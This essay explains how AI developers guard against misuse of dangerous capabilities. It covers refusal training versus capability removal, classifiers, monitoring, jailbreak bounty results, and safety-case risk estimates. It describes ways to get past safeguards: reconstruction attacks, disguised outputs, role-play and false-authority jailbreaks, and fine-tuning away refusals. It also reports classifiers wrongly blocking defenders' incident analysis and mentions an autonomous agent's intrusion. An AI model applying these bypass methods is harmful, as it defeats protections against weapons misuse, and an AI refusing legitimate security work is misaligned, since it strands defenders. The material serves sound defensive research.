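# When suppressing a dangerous AI capability counts as an adequate safeguard

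## Suppressing a capability, removing it, and what a safeguard has to achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, some of which bears on how to make weapons or break into computers. A developer who does not want a model to help with such things can either suppress the ability, which leaves it in the model but stops it from showing, or remove it, so that anyone who wants it has to teach it to the model again. Developers usually choose suppression, but when it is good enough remains an open question.

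Suppose someone asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily. The model may decline because the developer trained it to. A separate program may classify the question as dangerous and block it. Or the developer may have kept the relevant virology out of the training text, so the model gives a vague or wrong answer. In each case the person doesn't get the information, and can hardly tell from one exchange which of these happened.

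Test scores can also hide the difference between a suppressed capability and a missing one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, includes three biology tests with exact-match scoring. This method marks any reply that doesn't match the answer key as wrong, whether the model made a mistake or declined to answer, so a reader can't tell from these scores alone how many of Beam's wrong answers were refusals. The company classified refusals separately on several other biology tests, including one with free-form answers to research questions.

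### Capabilities, propensities and weights

A model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine what it writes in reply to a given input. Developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of pieces, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, they shape its behaviour, including how it follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines certain requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually with much smaller adjustments to the weights than in pretraining. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which creates a problem for safeguards.

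A capability is something a model can do if someone finds a way to draw it out, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that could explain a hazardous procedure but declines has the capability without the propensity. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction. They suspect that safeguards work differently on scientific knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, than on propensities such as toxicity or readiness to comply, which need no precise knowledge. Refusal training works on propensity, while a filter placed in front of the model changes neither its capabilities nor its propensities.

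How a model is released matters as much as how it is trained. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and answers requests sent through an app or an API, which is an interface for other software. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change its weights.

### The wrapper finding

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, set out to learn whether fine-tuning takes capabilities out of a model or merely covers them. They worked with models small enough to inspect, and with a definition of capability that looks past the output. In their setup each input $x$ has one part that tells the model which task to perform and another part, $x_d$, that carries the data. A model $M$ possesses capability $C$ if, for every input that calls for $C$, there is some layer $l$ of the network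 from which a simple linear readout recovers the right answer:

$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

The right answer need not survive to the last layer. A model that computes it halfway through and then prints something else still has the capability. (They call the definition idealised, and do not expect every capability of a real language model to fit it so neatly.)

Jain and colleagues pretrained a small model to count certain letters in a string, including *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, on data where the number of *b*s was often exactly one more than the number of *a*s. The model could therefore often get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. When pretraining had rarely included the *b* task, the model seems to have done this. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a* and damaged its ability to count *b*, and a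 linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity) could still recover the number of *a*s. Jain and colleagues call such a thin, local change a wrapper, meaning that the fine-tuned model computes $g \circ f_C$, where $f_C$ is the old function and $g$ is a small transformation applied to its output.

A second experiment is closer to the safety case. The researchers trained models on simple children's stories, some of which contained a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then retrained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. In one of these pairs, both models started out putting a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the model that had seen twists in pretraining was at 56% and the control at 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000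 steps the control had caught up. The two models had therefore differed internally even when they wrote twists equally often.

This is an early result on very small models, and the story figures call for some caution. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement. A gap of 25 points may therefore be a difference of only four stories. Some of the fine-tuning recipes barely suppressed even the visible behavior, and one left twists in 69% of stories before any retraining began. In some of the counting tests, more forceful fine-tuning also changed the underlying computation. The results therefore support the claim that fine-tuning often leaves a capability in place, but not that it can never remove one. The story experiment does offer a good way to check whether a capability remains.

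### Removal as a price

The control model, which never saw a twist, is the natural standard for removal. A capability is gone to the extent that teaching it again takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If the model relearns it with less training, some of it remained.

This makes removal a matter of degree. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". What counts as onerous depends on whether one is considering training steps or data. Extra training steps add little difficulty, because an attacker who can run a hundred almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be scarcer.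 Their own attacks used a research collection of harmless stand-in text, from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. They add that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to what an attacker gains from it.

With the same model, a laboratory that employs virologists may therefore be able to reach a capability that a hobbyist with a rented graphics card cannot.

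### Adequate against whom, and compared with what

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on who is trying to get past it, what access they have, whether the developer can repair it once it fails, and what the adversary could do without the model.

An assessment can depend almost entirely on the choice of adversary. A casual user may give up after one refusal, while a group with money can hire specialists and try for months. In some scenarios the adversary is the model itself, acting on aims that its developer did not intend. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, assumes a moderately sophisticated attacker who wants to build an indiscriminate weapon at home and gets the know-how by prompting the model. It excludes biological weapons because they need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. The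 tests used "abliterated" copies, which had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse. These copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient for assembly in a household or added anything to what is already on the web. The report attributes the missing detail to "concept collapse" in the edited models. If the editing caused that damage, a more careful attacker might have got better recipes, and the reassuring result holds only for the attacker the report assumed.

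Which safeguards matter depends on how much access an attacker has to the model. A person typing into a chat window sees only text. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, which gives an attacker more access while the company still controls the service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose not to run the filter that came with them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

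A developer can also repair a hosted model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading that model more than three million times a month. A safeguard on a hosted model can fail occasionally and still be adequate if the developer notices quickly and the failure does little harm in the meantime. A safeguard built into published weights has to withstand methods of attack invented after release.

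The last consideration is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other models and sources already allow. It depends on the baseline. The Apertus paper compares its stripped models with the web. Reflection AI compares Beam with other open-weight models and rates it "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it does not materially expand the threats relative to comparable open models. This second baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Under either baseline, an open-weight model protected only by refusal training can pass if the knowledge it refuses to give is already easy to get elsewhere.

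### What WMDP-Bio measures

To judge whether a capability has been removed, researchers also need to test whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. A public test of real weapons knowledge would reveal some of it, so they use proxy benchmarks, which test related but harmless knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one in biology, WMDP-Bio, along with companion sets for chemistry and cybersecurity.

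The test consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on six topics: dual-use virology, past bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), research on making pathogens more dangerous, viral vectors, and ways in which access to pathogens might widen. One question asks which viral vector delivers genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues list 1,520 biology questions, while later users work with 1,273, the number in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open-weight coding model. The four open models compared in that report score between 78% and 86%, against 25% for guessing. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, declined 0.6% of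 the questions and the others declined none, so the test measures knowledge and hardly measures willingness to answer.

Li and colleagues argue that a low score on the test is more informative than a high one. They say a low score means that the model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps, so it is not necessarily dangerous. Some evidence for the link between score and knowledge comes from 122 biology questions that they held back as too sensitive to publish. The models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge.

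Even so, a low score is weak evidence about real weapons work, partly because of the test's multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A fall from the mid-forties to 25% could therefore mean that a model has lost a test-taking trick but no knowledge of biology. For their own experiments, they dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868.

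A low score can also mean that a capability has been suppressed rather than removed. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method, which trains a finished model to lose specified knowledge. It cut the WMDP-Bio accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. Linear probes did little better than chance at recovering the knowledge. On a larger model, they also ran an automated search for prompts that would force out an answer. The search produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, but had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. Although these results look like removal, fine-tuning an unlearned model on cybersecurity text restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. They did not report the same experiment for biology, but they concluded that the method does not protect models whose weights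 are public, and warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a "false sense of model safety" after unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on unlearning, still measures forgetting by the drop in accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions.

The largest gap is between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Making a pathogen takes planning, troubleshooting and much tacit knowledge that people acquire at the bench and seldom write down. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) therefore includes tests of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed. These tests are closer to laboratory work, though they are still questions with answers. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of routine molecular biology, against a reference of 33% for human experts. Reflection AI nevertheless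 cautions that such scores do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow. Low scores do not establish this either, since a model that can no longer recall which mutation appears in which virus may still be competent at troubleshooting a failed cell culture. Missing facts probably make some difference, but WMDP-Bio does not measure how much.

### The position to test

A common position is that hosted and open-weight models need different safeguards. On this view, suppression is enough for a hosted model if it is combined with access control. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens traffic, verifies the identities of riskier customers, and fixes safeguards that fail. An open-weight model must lack the dangerous capability from the start, because an attacker can switch off superficial safeguards or train them away.

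The reasoning is attractive but still needs evidence. Li and colleagues aimed their unlearning method at hosted models because, they argued, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) gains nothing from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. They would keep the full model for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Practice also departs from the position for open models. Reflection AI says its pretraining filters for Beam target adult material and personal data, and it leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Its case for publishing the weights therefore rests largely on refusal training and marginal risk.

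For hosted models, whether the claim holds depends on how often determined people get past the safeguard and how quickly the developer finds out. For open weights, it depends on how hard it is for the people one is worried about to retrain the capability into the model, and on whether the model's lack of knowledge matters much when a user can supply the missing documents. The position also doesn't cover a model that misuses a capability on its own initiative, since it sorts safeguards by who holds the weights and assumes that the danger comes from a person.

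## How safeguards around a hosted model work

Suppose someone who hopes to start an outbreak asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily. The developer can stop them before the request reaches the model, while the model is answering, or in the days afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has safeguards at all of these points for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it concedes that each safeguard is imperfect and argues that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. These safeguards suppress the model's knowledge of virology without removing it, so anyone who gets past all of them can still use it.

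### The path of one request

Account checks are the first safeguard. A company can ask customers to identify themselves and keep its least restricted models for organisations it has vetted. This should keep most would-be attackers away from those models, but checks are much weaker on a service that anyone can join. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the model's successor, describes industrial-scale copying of advanced models through thousands of fake accounts. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

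An input classifier then reads the request. It will usually catch the question about the virus if the person asks it plainly, but it does worse if they scatter pieces of the question through a longer, harmless-looking text and have the model put them back together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reconstruction attack.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. Refusal training works on people who ask directly and give up when refused, but jailbreaks are designed to defeat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a model without classifiers refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts.

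An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if it turns dangerous, so it can catch a jailbreak that got past both the input classifier and the model. It can miss a disguised answer, such as one that uses innocent names for dangerous chemicals, because such text may look harmless to a classifier that checks it without the question.

Later monitoring looks for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as a weapons project spread over many ordinary questions. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose. It has since loosened the rule for eligible business customers, who can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system arrives. Under that system, customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Automated detection will continue,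 but human review by the customer is little help if the customer is misusing the model. Monitoring can interrupt a long project, but it happens too late to prevent the leak of a single decisive fact.

Once the company finds misuse, it can ban the account. The person can open another, but searching for a jailbreak takes many attempts, and each may be flagged. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

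The developer can also fix a safeguard after someone finds a way around it. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed its order because Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The weakness in the safeguards seems to have been minor, since every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Fixing a serious jailbreak that attackers were already using would be a harder test.

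Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks to decide which ones need urgent fixes. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. This rule applies the idea of marginal risk to individual jailbreaks, so a jailbreak can become less serious as other tools improve.

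### From written rules to a filter

Because refusal training does so badly against jailbreaks, safeguards depend heavily on classifiers. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic train theirs from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals.

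A model without refusal training writes requests in each category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples, rework them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add new model-generated attacks. They mix in ordinary harmless text and fine-tune language models to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

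The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens with the true label $y$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

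The sum penalises wrong estimates at every point in the answer. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, continues to train the classifier on ordinary text prediction, which makes training more stable. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt appeared to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

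The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use. In automated tests on chemical weapons, a later version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the unguarded model refused 14% of them. The later version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours therefore apply to the prototype, and the 0.38 points to the later version.

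### The 2026 successor

The first design did worse in Anthropic's further testing. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of these got answers to all eight that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some jailbreaks that got past the filter also made the model much less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions when they were undisguised, but 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of attack. The gap between the two attack scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the capability.

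The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question and so has a better chance of seeing through a disguise. It was also about 50% more expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system that check is a linear probe, the kind of simple readout that Jain and colleagues used to find hidden capabilities. It works on activity that the guarded model has already computed, which makes it almost free. When it finds an exchange suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier looks too, and the system combines their scores:

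$$z_{\mathrm{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$$

The combination does better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| System | Added compute, first design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
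| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. The first design added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while the final one adds less than 1%. Refusals also fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but less of that drop is due to the new design than it might seem, because the researchers' own version of the first design refused only 0.073%.

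The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so some of the difference could be luck. Bounty programmes may also miss the best attackers. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

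### How long the safeguards hold

Outside testers have seen similar progress but have still got past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. For certain kinds of malicious request, though, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. He also found that more capable models were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$), and credits the improvement to engineering effort.

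Seven hours is only one working day for an expert, though it is a long time for a curious amateur. Fable 5 appears harder to break. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although Anthropic acknowledges that the institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Not every company defends its models this well. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. They built attacks by combining 67 techniques, including role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, most of them adapted from public sources. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

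Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither method found one for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, estimates that finding one by random search, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

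These prices apply only to attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit. The tests left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which may matter most against a well-defended model. The results also varied by field. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, so the person asking about the virus might have had less success with Grok 4.5 than someone planning a cyberattack.

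A gap this wide limits what any one company can achieve. An attacker stopped by Fable 5 can try Gemini next, and if Gemini is capable enough to help, the strength of Fable's safeguards won't matter. Those safeguards still matter for anything Fable can do that other models can't.

### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to organisations Anthropic has vetted.

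The reason for the split is clearest in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk and low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. Penetration testing, in which someone looks for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission, is a high-risk dual use. The requests may look just like a criminal's. The difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it, which a vetting programme can check but a classifier can't reliably infer from the text.

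Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. An older and less capable Opus model usually answers requests for exploit development, as well as requests involving research and development in the life sciences. This fallback suppresses the capabilities that the new model has beyond the old one, while users still get whatever help the old model provides. When Fable 5 launched, safeguards of this kind activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

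Vetted users get only the exceptions they need. A life sciences programme, set up with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. A separate programme for security work currently offers older models with reduced safeguards and will soon include Mythos. Anthropic also uses Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. This lets customers benefit from the capability without being free to use it on any target.

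The line between the tiers can move quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic treated it as a bypass that warranted a new classifier when Fable 5 found vulnerabilities, but by the release of Fable 5.1 it allowed much of the same work. The company says that its cyber safeguards now interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often, partly because it permits more. A drop in blocked requests may therefore reflect a more accurate filter, looser rules, or both.

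### Theft and fine-tuning

These layers restrict access to the capability only while the developer controls the weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and would only have to overcome its refusal training. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a thief would gain as much from stealing the restricted version as the unrestricted one. A developer that relies on suppression therefore needs good security against theft as part of its argument that its safeguards prevent misuse. Removing the capability from the model would still offer some protection after a theft.

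People can also copy part of a capability without the weights, by training another model on a hosted model's answers. This is called distillation, and it was the purpose of the thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic considers it a safety risk because whoever makes the copy can release it without adequate safeguards. The company has blocked one well-known technique for new API accounts, and its classifiers send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

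Fine-tuning through an API creates a different problem, because the customer supplies examples that change the weights, even without seeing them. Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that refusal training often changes a model only superficially and leaves the capability intact, so a small amount of further training might remove the refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, using ten harmful examples and spending less than 20 cents. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken refusals, though less severely.

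A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model can inspect their training data, test the finished model and keep its classifiers running. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues showed that these checks could all fail together. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on data that looked harmless and got a model that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, in a form that classifiers did not recognise. The experiment used a model that is now old, so it doesn't show how well current services would do. It still gives developers good reason not to offer fine-tuning of their most dangerous models, or to retest their classifiers on each customer's version. Retesting matters particularly for probes, which read the guarded model's internal activity and may become less accurate when fine-tuning changes that activity.

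### Defenders on the wrong side of the filter

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about malware or viral genetics. The rate can be far higher for a security analyst or a virologist.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff first tried to use hosted models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They did in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

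Hugging Face didn't say which hosted models it had tried. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that it doesn't intend Fable 5's classifiers to block, and regards any such blocks as probable false positives. This does little to help a defender who is blocked during an attack. A vetting programme helps only defenders who have joined beforehand, and Hugging Face had not expected to need an exception.

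The company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. SANS, which trains security professionals, agrees with this advice and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions does not replace a model that defenders have already tested. Strict safeguards on hosted models thus give careful defenders a reason to keep an open-weight model, which they can run without those safeguards.

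## How developers argue that a hosted model is safe enough

A developer that protects a model with refusals, classifiers and account checks still has to show that these safeguards are strong enough. Developers usually argue this from two tests. They first test the model with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. If the model proves dangerous, they test it with the safeguards on, to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past.

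### Safeguards off, then on

For the first test, a developer typically uses a version of the model that it has trained to answer every request. If the developer tested the finished product instead, refusals could lower the model's score. The developer might then mistakenly conclude that the model isn't capable enough to need safeguards, even though the refusals are themselves a safeguard.

The first test is run without the safeguards, so it can't show whether they suffice. Fable and Mythos, for example, would do equally well without safeguards, but a member of the public can get much less out of Fable.

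Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below a danger threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer likewise first tries to argue that the model can't do the harm, which is called an inability argument, and has to base its case on its safeguards once that argument fails.

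OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both what Astra can do with loosened safeguards and how often it refuses harmful requests. With the looser restrictions meant for vetted security users, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. While being tested on a newer set of 20 flaws in a browser component, it also found and used two previously unknown ones. These are close to safeguards-off results, and they helped put Astra in OpenAI's highest risk category for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers only the model's own refusals and does not measure how much work an attacker would need to find the other 8.5%.

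### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to estimate harm from tests of safeguards, since a refusal rate alone doesn't establish the level of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, would help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

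The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to know to cause harm. It then pays a red team, people hired to attack the safeguards, to get answers using any prompts they like. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The developer then plots a curve for each attacker, showing how the number of requests fulfilled rises with the time spent evading the safeguards.

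Constant bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer measures the delay they would cause separately. It tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their totals. A second team works out that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

Next comes the step from effort to risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year and $D$ the expected damage from a successful one. Attackers differ in how long they will keep trying, which the distribution $f_T(t)$ describes, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. The expected harm per year is then

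$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. (The published formula for the first case uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant, but the definitions around it make clear that this is a slip.)

The success curve for the guarded assistant is the unguarded curve stretched out in time:

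$$p_{\mathrm{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\mathrm{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests. Evading the safeguards for that many requests takes another $E(r)$ days and doesn't bring the attacker any closer to a weapon.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 people a year each spend 60 days on an attempt. Without the assistant, each has a 0.1% chance of success, which makes 0.02 expected successes a year. With an unguarded assistant, the chance is 1%, which makes 0.2. Now suppose evading the safeguards takes 40 of the 60 days, so each person gets only as far as they would in 20 days with the unguarded assistant. If that gives them a 0.2% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.04 a year, which is 0.02 more than without the assistant. The assistant passes if the developer's limit is 0.05 added successes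 a year. If evasion takes only 10 days, and 50 days with the unguarded assistant give a 0.8% chance, the assistant adds 0.14 successes a year and fails.

The developer releases the model only if the estimate is below the limit, keeps testing after release, and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimate is likely to exceed the limit. This may mean improving safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

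Clymer and colleagues write that their estimate rests on assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". The weakest is probably the one in their simulations that the number of attempts stays the same even after somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on everything. News of an easy route could well attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The simulations also assume that a success does the same damage with or without the assistant, so the estimate leaves out any help that makes a weapon more harmful without making it more likely to work.

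Another doubtful assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. An attacker who knows that each answer will take hours of evasion might make that effort only for the two or three questions that matter and take the rest to a different model. The case also covers only novices, so it needs a separate claim that the assistant could not raise the risk above the limit in any other way. The evidence for that claim is "expert assessment", as is much of the evidence for the other claims. A developer can always choose more pessimistic numbers, but there have been too few real attempts to know how pessimistic they need to be.

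### Repair time

The calculation treats the safeguards as if their strength were constant. In practice they fail suddenly when someone finds a bypass, and stay broken until the developer notices and repairs them. A simpler sum shows how much this matters:

$$\text{harmful uses} = \text{uses per day} \times (\text{days to detect} + \text{days to repair})$$

Suppose five attackers each use a bypass twice a day (these numbers are again invented). If the developer detects the bypass after four days and repairs it in another three, it allows 70 harmful uses. If the bypass stays open for a year, it allows 3,650.

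| Invented case | Uses per day | Days to detect | Days to repair | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 3 | 70 |
| Slower repair | 10 | 4 | 14 | 180 |
| Three times as many attackers | 30 | 4 | 3 | 210 |
| Slower detection | 10 | 30 | 3 | 330 |
| Open for a year | 10 | – | – | 3,650 |

Fixing bypasses quickly can make up for much of a safeguard's weakness. If somebody breaks a safeguard every month and the developer fixes it within seven days each time, it allows 840 harmful uses a year. A much stronger safeguard that somebody breaks only once, but that stays broken for the year, allows more than four times as many. A developer that measures only how long it takes to find a bypass will wrongly rank the second safeguard as safer.

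Delay in fixing a bypass does more harm if the bypass spreads. If the number of attackers doubles every week, four weeks of exposure allow 1,050 harmful uses, compared with 280 if the number stays steady. Even the 70 uses in the starting case may be far too many. A repair can't take back an answer that someone already has, so this calculation is a good guide only when each use does limited harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers.

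Clymer and colleagues consider the second situation. In one of their simulations, which uses example numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The annual risk takes three months to rise past the limit because people planning an attack still need time to finish it, so the developer's one month for corrections is short enough. A month would be far too long if an attacker could get from the jailbreak to the attack in a few days.

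Developers already organise their work partly around repairing safeguards. OpenAI has a round-the-clock rapid-response team for Astra. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the assessment of biological and chemical weapons includes evidence on how available publicly known universal jailbreaks are and how they get fixed.

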